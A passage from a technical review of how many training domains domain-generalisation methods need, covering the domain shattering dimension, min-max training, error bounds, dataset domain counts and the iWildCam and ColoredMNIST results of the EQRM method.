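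| Predictors in the class | Tolerated share of bad domains | Domains needed if one predictor is good everywhere | Domains needed via whole risk distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 94 | 530 |
| $10^{100}$ | 0.1 | 2,214 | 11,698 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 986 | 52,984 |
| $10^{100}$ | 0.01 | 23,209 | 1,169,737 |

The counts in the third column grow roughly as $1/\gamma$ and those in the last as $1/\gamma^2$. When one predictor is good in every domain, the learner can reject another as soon as it does badly in a single training domain. Otherwise, the learner may have to distinguish a predictor that fails in 20% of domains from one that fails in 21%, and chance variation in the number of failures obscures that difference until there are thousands of domains.

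### The domain shattering dimension

Counting predictors is crude, because many of them behave alike and most classes are infinite. Dwork and colleagues replace the count with a quantity that they call the domain shattering dimension. For a threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\rho$, a class of predictors shatters a set $S$ of domains if for every subset $E$ of $S$ it contains a predictor $f_E$ with

$$R^e(f_E) < \tau - \rho \ \text{ for } e \in E, \qquad R^e(f_E) > \tau \ \text{ for } e \in S \setminus E.$$

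The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Take $\tau = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.1$, and suppose four predictors have these error rates in two hospitals:

| Predictor | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The four predictors shatter the pair, because every combination of success and failure occurs. They would not if predictor 4 had an error of 0.28 in hospital 2, since 0.28 is neither below 0.2 nor above 0.3. Shattering three hospitals takes eight predictors, and in general $d$ is at most $\log_2 N$.

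For a larger example, suppose the scanners of ten manufacturers each leave a different mark on their images. For each manufacturer, a predictor can interpret the mark correctly, with an error of 0.1 in that manufacturer's hospitals, or the wrong way round, with an error of 0.4. The class contains all 1,024 combinations. It shatters ten hospitals with scanners from ten different manufacturers, but no set of eleven, because two would share a manufacturer. So $d = 10$, and evidence about nine manufacturers gives no information about the tenth.

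The learning method that goes with this dimension is min-max training, which picks the predictor whose largest measured error in any training domain is smallest:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \max_{i \le m} \hat R^{e_i}(f).$$

Ordinary training on pooled data can fail at this task. In a toy example from Dwork and colleagues, one predictor has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and another has an error of 0 in half the domains and 0.5 in the other half. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25. Min-max training selects the first once the training data include a domain of each kind, without needing the values of $\tau$ or $\rho$.

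If every measured error is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and some predictor has an error of at most $\tau - \rho - 2\varepsilon$ everywhere, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of domains that are bad for $\hat f$ is at most

$$c\,\frac{d \log^2 m + \log(1/\delta)}{m},$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. The proof has two parts. First, the largest measured error of $\hat f$ cannot exceed that of the good predictor, so the true error of $\hat f$ is below $\tau - \rho$ in every training domain. Second, no predictor that does so well in training is likely to be bad in many new domains. To show this, the proof adds a ghost sample of $m$ further domains, pools all $2m$, and splits the pool at random into training and ghost halves. If a predictor is bad in more than a quarter of a share $\gamma$ of the pool, all its bad domains land in the ghost half with probability at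 most $(1-\gamma/4)^m$. A combinatorial lemma limits the number of patterns of success and failure on the pool to $m^{O(d \log m)}$, and a union bound over them produces the $d\log^2 m$.

This union bound is valid because the proof fixes the pool before it lists the patterns, so the only randomness left is in how the pool is split. The quantile proof did not separate its list from the sample in this way.

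The logarithms greatly increase the number of domains required, however. With $c = 1$, $d = 10$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 8,100 domains. For the scanner example, counting the 1,024 predictors gives 95. The theorem is useful mainly because it also covers infinite classes, for which counting gives no bound.

### The matching lower bound

The scanner example also shows why the number of domains can't fall far below $d/\gamma$. Suppose 60% of hospitals use a neutral scanner with which every predictor is right, and the ten manufacturers share the other 40% equally. A coin toss that the learner cannot see decides the correct interpretation of each mark. If the training hospitals include fewer than half of the manufacturers, at least six are missing, and these supply at least 24% of all hospitals. The learner has to guess how to interpret each missing manufacturer's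 mark and gets half wrong on average, so the expected share of bad hospitals is at least 12%.

Turning this argument into a theorem, Dwork and colleagues prove that the share of bad domains is at least of order

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

for any learning method on some domain distribution. The upper bound has the same form apart from $\log^2 m$, so a count proportional to $d/\gamma$ is a fact about the problem and not a weakness of one proof. The constants are another matter. For $d = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the part of the lower bound that contains $d$ requires only seven domains, against 8,100 from the upper bound with $c=1$. The dimension therefore tells us how the number grows, but it doesn't give a usable number for a particular project.

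The lower bound cannot hold for every family of domains as given. If the domains share no inputs and the learner knows the family in advance, it can output a predictor that is best in every domain without any training data, however large $d$ is. Dwork and colleagues therefore extend the family slightly by adding one neutral domain, in which every predictor is always right, and one counterpart for each of the $d$ shattered domains. Each counterpart mixes the neutral domain with a copy of the original domain with all labels reversed, giving the copy weight $\lambda = (\tau-\rho)/(1-\tau)$.

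With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 0.29. A predictor from the class with error $r$ in the original has error $\lambda(1-r)$ in the counterpart, so no predictor can have an error below 0.22 in both. Until the learner sees which of the two is present, it can only guess. The extension leaves $d$ unchanged, but the lower bound then applies to an error threshold just under 0.22 instead of 0.3. Dwork and colleagues list this mismatch, along with the extended family, among the remaining gaps.

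### From many domains to none

The standard measure of the complexity of a class of predictors is its VC dimension $V$, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign labels in every possible combination. Dwork and colleagues prove that $d$ is at most of order $V\log(1/\rho)$ whatever the domains are, and that some classes reach this order. So $d$ is finite whenever $V$ is, and any class that can be learned from enough data in one domain can also be learned across domains, provided that one of its predictors works in all of them.

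The value of $d$ can exceed $V$. For example, predictors on the whole numbers that output 1 from some cutoff upwards and 0 below it form a class with $V = 1$. Dwork and colleagues build domains in which moving the cutoff takes the error back and forth across 0.3, in a different pattern in each domain. Thirty-two cutoffs can shatter five such domains, but only with a margin below 1/132. Differences in error that small rarely matter in practice. For a fixed margin, $d$ grows at most in proportion to $V$.

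For a large neural network, $V$ runs into the millions, so this upper limit on $d$ is not very informative. But $d$ can be much smaller if the domains are alike. If no predictor's error differs by more than $\rho$ between any two domains, one training domain is enough, because an error below $\tau-\rho$ there guarantees an error below $\tau$ in every domain.

One domain is also enough when all domains share a labelling rule and differ only moderately in how common each input is. Suppose each input's frequency in every domain is between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times its frequency in some reference population. A classifier's error rates in any two domains then differ by a factor of at most $1/0.9^2$, or about 1.23, so an error rate below 0.243 in one domain guarantees an error rate below 0.3 in all the others.

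The learner needs no training domains if the predictors disagree only on inputs that never occur, because they then all have the same error in any given domain, however complex the class is on those inputs. Cases like this are why the complexity of the model alone cannot determine the number of domains needed. That number depends on whether the available domains can separate the predictors. Like the VC dimension, $d$ is generally hard to compute.

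### When every predictor fails somewhere

The fast $1/m$ rate depends on having a predictor that is good everywhere. *Rural Readiness* contains a theorem that shows what happens as this assumption weakens. Dwork and colleagues there consider all predictors that fail in at most a share $\gamma_0$ of the training domains. With high probability, each of these predictors fails, by a slightly higher error threshold, in a share of new domains no larger than

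$$\gamma_0 + c\left(\sqrt{\gamma_0 a} + a\right), \qquad a = \frac{d\log^2(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

When $\gamma_0 = 0$, only $a$ remains, which gives the fast rate. For a fixed positive $\gamma_0$, the square-root term eventually dominates, so halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many domains.

Tolerating some failures does save labels. In the 2025 paper's analysis, min-max training requires accurate error estimates for every predictor in every training domain. This takes on the order of $(V + \log(m/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ labelled samples per domain, so the total grows in proportion to $m$. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) likewise separates the number of domains from the number of samples in each, and limits the probability that the estimates fail in any one domain to $\delta/2m$ so that all $m$ hold simultaneously.

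The method in *Rural Readiness* instead picks a training domain at random, draws a small batch of labelled samples from it, and records which predictors have a high error on the batch. After many rounds, it returns the predictor that had a high error in the fewest rounds. For a constant $\gamma_0$, the total number of labels is of order $V$, up to logarithms, however many domains there are, but the number of domains still has to grow with $d$.

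### Average error and the limits of unlimited data

An agency that cares about average error faces a different lower bound. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, study the excess error, which is how much worse a learned predictor is on average than the best possible one. Their hard instance has only $K$ possible inputs. Each input's label is fixed within a domain but can differ between domains. The label equals 1 with an unknown probability at least $h/2$ away from one half.

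If a certain shadow on a scan means a tumour in 55% of hospitals and an artefact in the other 45%, the best single prediction for all hospitals is "tumour". From unlimited scans at one hospital, a learner can find out only what the shadow means there, which is equivalent to seeing one toss of a biased coin. The learner needs about 270 hospitals to identify the more common meaning by majority vote with 95% confidence.

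For unlimited data per domain and $m$ at least as large as the VC dimension, the theorem of Wang, Wu and Zhang puts the excess error of the best learning method, in the worst case, at no less than

$$c \min\left\{\frac{K-1}{mh},\ \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{m}}\right\}.$$

Limited data can only make the task harder. The square root applies when labels vary a lot between domains, so an excess error of $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ domains. The coin argument supports this part, but the factor $K-1$ is more doubtful. At $h = 1$ every domain has the same labels, so unlimited data from one domain containing all $K$ inputs would leave no excess error, yet the formula stays positive. The factor makes sense only if the learner sees just some of the inputs in each domain, whereas Wang, Wu and Zhang describe all domains as sharing the same inputs.

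This is consistent with the faster rate for min-max training, which assumes that some predictor is good in every domain. No such predictor exists if the correct label of the same input keeps changing between domains.

### Upper bounds for average error

Ordinary training nearly achieves this square-root rate. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove that for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every predictor's average risk exceeds its average training loss by at most

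$$2\mathcal{R}_{mn} + 2\mathcal{R}_m + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_m$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class on $m$ examples. Each example gets a random sign of $+1$ or $-1$, and $\mathcal{R}_m$ measures how well the losses of the best-matching predictor line up with the signs, averaged over all choices of signs. For linear predictors with bounded weights, it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. A class flexible enough to produce any pattern of losses has a complexity of 1/2, which makes the bound useless.

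The number of domains this bound requires depends on how flexible the model is, not on how the domains differ. The bound is weak for small $m$ even without the complexity terms. At 95% confidence, the last term alone exceeds 1 with fewer than 20 domains and falls to 0.1 only at 1,972. Li and colleagues conclude that models for new domains should be simpler than models for known ones, and that developers should tune them on whole held-out domains. This practical advice doesn't depend on the bound's constants.

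*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022) shows that ordinary training on $m$ domains with $n$ examples each has an excess error of order $1/\sqrt{mn} + 1/\sqrt{m}$ for typical model classes. A method claimed to beat ordinary training in theory has to converge faster or use extra assumptions about the domains. The revised version of the paper adds lower bounds on the excess error of any method.

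Li and colleagues also use Cantelli's inequality to convert a bound on the average risk across domains into one that holds for most domains. At least 90% of domains have a risk no more than three standard deviations above the average. If the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05, at least 90% of domains have a risk of 0.25 or less.

Wang, Bai and colleagues, whose 2026 paper extends Rademacher theory to domain generalisation, try to make the count depend on the domains as well. Their bound has complexity terms, a term that shrinks only with $n$, and a term for the sampling of domains of order

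$$\sqrt{\frac{(C-1)\ln(2/\delta)}{m\,\kappa}}.$$

$C$ measures how far domains can depart from their overall average in the model's internal representation. It is 1 if all domains are identical, and 10 if each covers a different tenth of the inputs evenly. $\kappa$, which must be positive, is a lower bound on the curvature of the space in which the representations lie. For a given precision, the domain-sampling term requires a number of domains proportional to $(C-1)/\kappa$.

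The dependence on $C$ is plausible, since similar domains should be easier to learn from. The role of curvature is less convincing. Shrinking every representation by the same factor, and rescaling the classifier to match, changes no predictions or risks. Yet shrinking a sphere raises its curvature, so the formula appears to imply better generalisation from fewer domains. The proof assumes that the difference in risk between two domains is no larger than the distance between them, and this assumption fails on a small enough sphere. The theorem also assumes one labelling rule for all domains, which excludes the hard instance of Wang, Wu and Zhang.

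In the experiments, the gap between test and training error was mostly smaller with smaller spheres. A smaller gap need not mean a lower test error, and Wang, Bai and colleagues found that a single small sphere made training difficult. They also tried one, two, three and six source domains on three image datasets, and the gap usually shrank as the number grew. However, they made the six domains by mixing the image statistics of pairs of source domains, so the six were not independent draws.

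### From 2 to 192 domains

Wang, Wu and Zhang tested much larger numbers of domains with ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in red or green. Each label indicates whether the digit is below 5, but the dataset's makers reversed a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly by shape scores 75%. The domains differ only in the probability that colour matches the label. Wang, Wu and Zhang drew this probability uniformly between 0 and 1 for each training domain, and tested on a domain where colour is unrelated to the label.

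They trained nine methods on 2 to 192 domains and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives test accuracy for three of the methods, with models selected using data from the training domains. Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst training domain, much like min-max training.

| Training domains | Plain training | Invariant risk minimisation | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 67.1% |
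| 6 | 71.4% | 59.1% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% | 72.2% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.4% |

With plain training, increasing the number of domains from 4 to 10 added 5.3 percentage points, and increasing it from 10 to 192 added only 2.1. The number of domains mattered far more than the choice between plain training and Group DRO. That isn't surprising, because the test domain lies in the middle of the range.

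The experiment supports the claim that more domains help, but it doesn't test the theorem's rate. With 48 times as many domains, the distance to the 75% ceiling shrank by a factor of about 13, whereas a $1/\sqrt{m}$ law would give about 7. The theorem concerns the worst case, so faster improvement doesn't contradict it. Each domain supplied the same number of images, so the total amount of data also grew with the number of domains. Wang, Wu and Zhang repeated the test with between 1,000 and 20,000 images per domain and again saw accuracy rise with the number of domains, but these results came from single runs, and accuracy fluctuated widely at 1,000 images per domain.

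The first few domains bring most of the gain because the learner has only one misleading cue to ignore. On pooled data, an ideal classifier would use colour over shape only if colour matched the label in more than 75% or fewer than 25% of the images. The average over four random domains falls outside this range with probability 8%, and the average over ten with probability 0.5%. This effect alone would give an accuracy of about 73% with four domains. Real networks do worse, probably because some digits are hard to read, and even a weak association with colour can then change the prediction.

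Cameras and hospitals differ in many ways at once. Suppose each image carried $k$ independent cues like colour, and a classifier added up the evidence from shape and from every cue. With $m$ training domains, each cue's accidental association with the label shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, but the combined effect of the cues scales as $\sqrt{k/m}$, so the number of domains has to grow in proportion to $k$ to keep that effect constant. With 100 cues, this classifier would score about 56% after training on ten domains, 66% after 100 and 75% after 1,000.

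## How many independent domains real datasets contain

Few public datasets have nearly as many domains as these results require. The table covers the seven image datasets in DomainBed, which developers often use to test new methods, and the ten datasets in WILDS. The counts come from Wang, Wu and Zhang and from Koh and colleagues, and include the domains used for tuning and testing.

| Dataset | One domain is | Domains | Average samples per domain |
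|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed (seven datasets) | a colouring or rotation of digits, an image style, an older dataset or a camera | 3 to 6 | 2,500 to 98,000 |
| Camelyon17 | a hospital | 5 | 91,000 |
| CivilComments | toxic or non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities | 16 | groups overlap |
| PovertyMap | the urban or rural areas of a country | 46 | 430 |
| GlobalWheat | a session of photographing wheat at one site | 47 | 140 |
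| RxRx1 | a batch of cell experiments | 51 | 2,500 |
| FMoW | satellite images of one region in one year | 80 | 6,500 |
| iWildCam | a camera | 323 | 630 |
| Amazon | a product reviewer | 2,586 | 210 |
| Py150 | a software repository | 8,421 | 18 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | molecules with the same core structure, or scaffold | 120,084 | 3.6 |

The number of reviewers in the Amazon dataset is uncertain, because Koh and colleagues list 2,586 in their overview but report 5,008 in the training set alone. CivilComments doesn't test new domains, since every group in its test set also appears in training.

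In a DomainBed dataset with four domains, holding one out for testing leaves only three for training. Even with six independent domains used only to test a predictor fixed in advance, we could be 95% confident only that the largest of the six risks bounds the risk in at least 61% of new domains, because $0.61^6$ is about 0.05. DomainNet, the largest dataset in the collection, has 586,575 images but only six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. These were not drawn at random from a population of styles, so it is also unclear what a new domain would be.

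Two papers from mid-2026 still use the same datasets. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses five of the DomainBed datasets. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses FMoW and iWildCam, with only 64 cameras for training.

### Too few domains or too few samples in each

Eastwood and colleagues tested EQRM on iWildCam and OGB-MolPCBA because both have many test domains. iWildCam has 243 training cameras, far fewer than the 32,482 domains that even the least demanding form of their quantile theorem requires for a tolerance of 0.1. OGB-MolPCBA has enough training scaffolds, 44,930, but they average only 7.8 molecules each. Each of its 43,793 test scaffolds contains a single molecule.

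The theorem also needs accurate risk measurements in all training domains at once. If a single fixed predictor's error rate is measured on eight independent samples in each of 44,930 domains, Hoeffding's inequality allows a measurement error of up to 0.95 at 95% confidence, which makes the bound useless. With 243 domains and 194 samples in each (the median number of images per iWildCam camera), the margin is 0.15. Even that is optimistic, because some cameras have far fewer images, and one has only one. Cameras also take photographs in bursts, so the images are not independent.

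Adding more domains cannot fully make up for having few samples in each. Suppose one predictor is wrong on 10% of samples in every domain, while another is always right in 90% of domains and always wrong in the rest. Their 0.95-quantile risks are 0.1 and 1. With one sample per domain, both predictors make an error in about a tenth of domains, so even infinitely many domains would not distinguish them. With two samples per domain, the first predictor gets both wrong in 1% of domains and the second does so in 10%. In general, if $R$ is the risk in a domain, $n$ samples per domain reveal only the first $n$ moments of its distribution, which are the averages of $R, R^2, \dots, R^n$ over domains. Those moments usually leave a range of possible values for a quantile.

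Average risk has no such problem, since it is itself the first moment. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, nevertheless argues for a minimum number of samples in that case too. The proposed requirement has the form

$$n \ge \frac{a}{\epsilon^2 m} + \frac{b}{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, $a$ depends on the confidence level and $b$ grows with the VC dimension. The second term does not shrink as $m$ grows. But Zheng derives it from an upper bound on error, which can show that a sample size is sufficient and never that a smaller one fails. The proof also assumes that one classifier fitted to all domains has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each domain. In fact it can't be lower, and it is usually higher.

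The Amazon dataset suits quantile risk better than either dataset Eastwood and colleagues chose, because it has thousands of domains with roughly 200 reviews in each. Koh and colleagues already score it by the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, which corresponds to the 0.9-quantile of the error rate. Plain training reached a 10th-percentile accuracy of 53.8% on new reviewers.

### Correlated domains count for less

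The counts in the table would measure the evidence only if the domains were independent. Suppose the risks in $m$ hospitals each have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of them has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar R) = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big).$$

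The average of $m_{\text{eff}}$ independent risks has variance $\sigma^2/m_{\text{eff}}$. Equating the two gives the effective number of domains:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

| Correlation ρ | 20 hospitals count as | 100 hospitals | 1,000 hospitals | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
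| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

At $\rho = 0.1$, a hundred hospitals count as about nine independent ones, and no number of hospitals counts as more than ten. If each risk is a sum $R_i = \mu + A + B_i$, where $A$ is an influence that all the hospitals share, such as a national funding rule, and $B_i$ is particular to hospital $i$, then $\rho$ is the share of the variance that comes from $A$. The limit exists because adding hospitals averages out the $B_i$ but not $A$.

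The effective number also depends on what we want to estimate, so we can't compute it once and use it in every formula that assumes independence. If the risks are jointly normal with $\rho = 0.1$, a hundred hospitals count as nine for estimating the average risk, but as about 21 for estimating the share of hospitals above the 0.9-quantile. They count as about 44 for the test that uses the largest held-out risk as a bound on that quantile. The probability that all hundred avoid the worst tenth of the risk distribution is 1%, which is far above the 0.003% for independent hospitals but still acceptable.

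Nobody knows $\rho$ for most datasets, but we can estimate it roughly for GlobalWheat, because Koh and colleagues report the accuracy of plain training in each of its 21 test sessions, which come from only five institutes.

| Institute | Test sessions | Range of accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Queensland | 11 | 29.0% to 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Kansas State University | 4 | 48.7% to 53.2% | 50.9% |
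| CIMMYT | 3 | 48.0% to 63.3% | 56.5% |
| TERRA-REF | 2 | 16.0% to 17.9% | 17.0% |
| University of Saskatchewan | 1 | 77.1% | 77.1% |

An analysis of variance on these accuracies gives a correlation of about 0.5 between sessions at the same institute. If sessions at different institutes are independent, the 21 sessions count as about five for estimating average accuracy. The training set is even less balanced, because one French institute, Arvalis, ran 12 of its 18 sessions. With the same correlation, those 18 would count as about four. However, the correlation estimate depends heavily on TERRA-REF, whose photographs have strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves. Without its two sessions, the correlation falls below 0.1, so five institutes are too few to measure it well.

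RxRx1 has a similar structure. All 51 batches come from one company's laboratory in Salt Lake City, and they cover only four types of human cell. Plain training scored 19.4% on the tuning batches and 29.9% on the test batches. Koh and colleagues attribute this gap to the tuning batches containing less of the cell type on which the model does best. A random sample of these batches supports conclusions about further batches from the same laboratory, but not about how much laboratories differ.

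FMoW has 80 domains because it combines 16 years with five regions. Satellite images of Europe in 2011 and 2012 show mostly the same buildings and roads, so the second year adds little to the first. Images from years further apart are probably less alike, which a single $\rho$ for all pairs cannot represent.

An effective number of domains can account for correlation between domains, but it cannot correct for biased selection. Koh and colleagues put European wheat sessions in the GlobalWheat training set and North American and Australian ones in the test set, and in OGB-MolPCBA they put the largest scaffolds in the training set and the smallest in the test set. WILDS also includes only datasets on which performance drops in new domains, so its results probably overstate the drop for a typical model.

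### Drawing 100 hospitals at random

Eastwood and colleagues propose training on 100 randomly drawn US hospitals. These hospitals can still share funders and service providers, but random selection makes this dependence harmless as long as the guarantee concerns only the hospitals on the list from which the 100 were drawn.

Take a predictor that somebody has already frozen, and treat its risk at each of the $N$ hospitals on the list as a fixed number. Suppose $K$ of these risks exceed some level $t$. A random sample of $m$ different hospitals misses all $K$ with probability

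$$\frac{N-K}{N}\cdot\frac{N-K-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-K-m+1}{N-m+1} \;\le\; \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^m.$$

Only the choice of hospitals is random, so it doesn't matter why the $K$ hospitals have a high risk. If 500 out of 5,000 hospitals fail because they all use the same scanner, the probability that a random sample of 30 includes none of them is below $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, and it would be the same if they failed for 500 unrelated reasons. In the formula for $\rho$, every hospital on the list has the same $A$, so $A$ is part of the quantity we want to know and no longer a source of error. Correlation would matter again if the researcher drew scanner companies at random instead of hospitals.

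The random split of iWildCam follows this design on a small scale, so clusters of cameras in one region do not invalidate conclusions about the cameras on its list. The split's one flaw is that Koh and colleagues removed test images of species absent from the training set, even though a new camera could well photograph such a species.

The hospital proposal leaves several gaps:

- **Training on all 100.** The quantile theorem guarantees nothing with so few domains, so the researcher should hold out 30 of the hospitals to certify the 0.9-quantile.
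- **Refusals.** If 30% of all hospitals would refuse to take part, the sample represents only the willing 70%. A guarantee for 90% of those covers just 63% of the full list.
- **Hospitals and patients.** A model could work in 90% of hospitals and still fail most patients if the largest hospitals are the ones where it fails. Choosing hospitals with probability proportional to their number of patients would turn the guarantee into one about patients.

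The guarantee doesn't cover new hospitals or later years, because neither is on the list. A software update that reached every scanner next year would change all the risks at once. Measuring more hospitals this year would still give the researcher only one observation of how years differ.

### What EQRM achieved with the available domains

In 2022, Eastwood and colleagues trained EQRM on iWildCam with five values of $\alpha$ and measured the loss on each of the 48 test cameras.

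| Training method | Mean loss | Median | 0.9-quantile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| EQRM, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 5.26 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

EQRM with a high $\alpha$ did clearly better than plain training here. But $\alpha$ matches the quantile less closely than Eastwood and colleagues suggest. Training at $\alpha = 0.9$ and at 0.99 gave the lowest loss at those quantiles, but training at 0.9 also gave the lowest median loss. Training at 0.25 was worse than plain training even at the 0.25-quantile, with a loss of 0.46 against 0.42.

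On OGB-MolPCBA, plain training had a slightly lower mean loss than EQRM at $\alpha = 0.99$ (0.051 against 0.053), but EQRM lowered the 0.9-quantile from 0.13 to 0.11 and the largest loss from 16.04 to 7.16. Each test scaffold has only one molecule, so these are quantiles over molecules, and the largest loss depends on a single molecule. The published quantiles for three other methods cannot be right. For invariant risk minimisation, the quantiles imply a loss of at least 0.52 in three quarters of domains, and so a mean of at least 0.39, but the reported mean is 0.073. These quantiles are identical to the iWildCam figures for the same method, so this looks like a copying error.

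The DomainBed datasets have too few domains to compare quantiles, so Eastwood and colleagues reported accuracy averaged over the choice of test domain. Across five datasets, their method, EQRM, scored 64.1%, compared with 63.3% for plain training and 64.6% for CORAL, which aligns the statistics of a network's features across domains. EQRM's largest gain over plain training was 1.7 points, on photographs from four wildlife cameras, where plain training's margin of error was 1.8 points.

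Jiang and colleagues have since compared the methods with five random seeds each. They measured accuracy and not quantile risk.

| Test | Plain training | EQRM |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, accuracy | 42.3% ± 5.5 | 40.8% ± 6.6 |
| FMoW, accuracy | 46.7% ± 1.0 | 46.9% ± 0.6 |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 30.7% ± 1.9 | 28.9% ± 1.6 |

None of these differences is large compared with the variation between seeds. They are consistent with the quantile results but aren't evidence of a general advantage. The worst-region score is also a poor test of EQRM, because the training domains were years rather than regions.

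*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) evaluates a method designed to withstand shifts like those between its training domains. The method improved scores by much less than they varied between domains. With so much variation, testing on only a few domains can easily favour a method that does worse on new ones.

EQRM can nevertheless perform well with very few domains. The clearest example is the original version of ColoredMNIST, which has two training domains. Colour matches the label for 80% of digits in one and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test domain. Plain training scored 27.9% on the test domain. EQRM scored 71.4% when it started from a plainly trained network, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on grey digits. It scored only 53.4% when it started from random weights.

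Nobody can locate the 0.99-quantile from two risks, and a test domain with the colours reversed hardly looks like a third draw from the same $Q$. EQRM succeeded because a high $\alpha$ pushes the two training risks towards equality, and a predictor that relies on colour has different risks in the two domains. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) calls it questionable to use the training risk distribution in place of the test one, which is a sound objection when there are so few domains. It recommends its own method partly because it can run with only two training domains, but that does not guarantee that the method will generalise. Two domains are enough in ColoredMNIST because the shape of a digit predicts its label equally well in every domain. The makers of the dataset ensured this, and nobody could establish it from two risks alone.

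## Assumptions about how domains differ that reduce the number needed

As ColoredMNIST shows, a restriction on how domains can differ can replace many sampled domains. When the shifts have a known form, one domain can rule out a whole family of predictors, and a handful may leave only one. Without any restriction, each new domain adds only one more observation of whether a predictor fails. A guarantee that relies on a restriction covers only domains that satisfy it.

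### One cause, one effect and two domains

Eastwood and colleagues illustrate this with a small linear model in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2.$$

$X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent with mean zero and variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. For example, $X_1$ could be exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the severity of an illness and $X_2$ a symptom score that some hospitals record more carefully than others. The predictor $\beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2$ has a mean squared error of

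$$(\beta_1+\beta_2-1)^2\sigma_1^2 + (\beta_2-1)^2\sigma_Y^2 + \beta_2^2\sigma_2^2.$$

Suppose $\sigma_1^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_Y^2 = 2$ everywhere, while $\sigma_2^2$ is 0.5 in one hospital and 2 in another. Plain training on equal amounts of data from both gives $\beta_1 = 0.38$ and $\beta_2 = 0.62$, with errors of 0.49 in the first hospital and 1.05 in the second. In a third hospital with $\sigma_2^2 = 20$, the error is 7.9.

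Only the last term differs between hospitals, so a predictor can have the same error in both only if $\beta_2 = 0$. The best such predictor is the causal one, with $\beta_1 = 1$, and its error is 2 in every hospital, however noisy the symptom score. Two domains are therefore enough to find it, given unlimited data in each. But it does worse than plain training in any hospital where $\sigma_2^2$ is below 4.5, so it is a good choice only if hospitals with very noisy scores matter.

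As $\alpha$ approaches 1, EQRM finds the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is equal in all training domains. By the recovery theorem, this is the causal predictor if $Y$ is a linear function of the observed inputs plus noise, the loss is squared error, the causal predictor has the same risk in every domain, and no other linear predictor has an equal risk across domains that is as low or lower.

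The final condition determines how many domains the theorem needs. It holds if there is one baseline domain and, for each input that is an effect of $Y$, one more domain that shifts that input by a constant. Ten effects would therefore require eleven domains. The remaining inputs only have to vary enough for ordinary regression to separate them. If none of the inputs is an effect of $Y$, one domain is enough, because ordinary regression finds the causal predictor.

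Eastwood and colleagues also claim that it is enough to fix each input at a non-zero constant in one domain. This fails once $Y$ has two effects. Suppose we add $X_3 = Y + N_3$ to the example, with $\sigma_Y^2 = 2$ and the other variances equal to 1. Three further domains fix $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ in turn, with $X_2$ and $X_3$ fixed at $\sqrt{0.5}$. The predictor $-\tfrac{5}{11}X_1 + \tfrac{8}{11}(X_2 + X_3)$ has an error of 1.47 in all four domains, lower than the causal predictor's error of 2. The published argument omits the correlation between the remaining effects and the noise in $Y$. The theorem still holds because its final condition excludes this case.

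Even in the original example, recovery depends on which variance differs between domains:

| Variance that differs | Lowest-risk predictor with equal risks |
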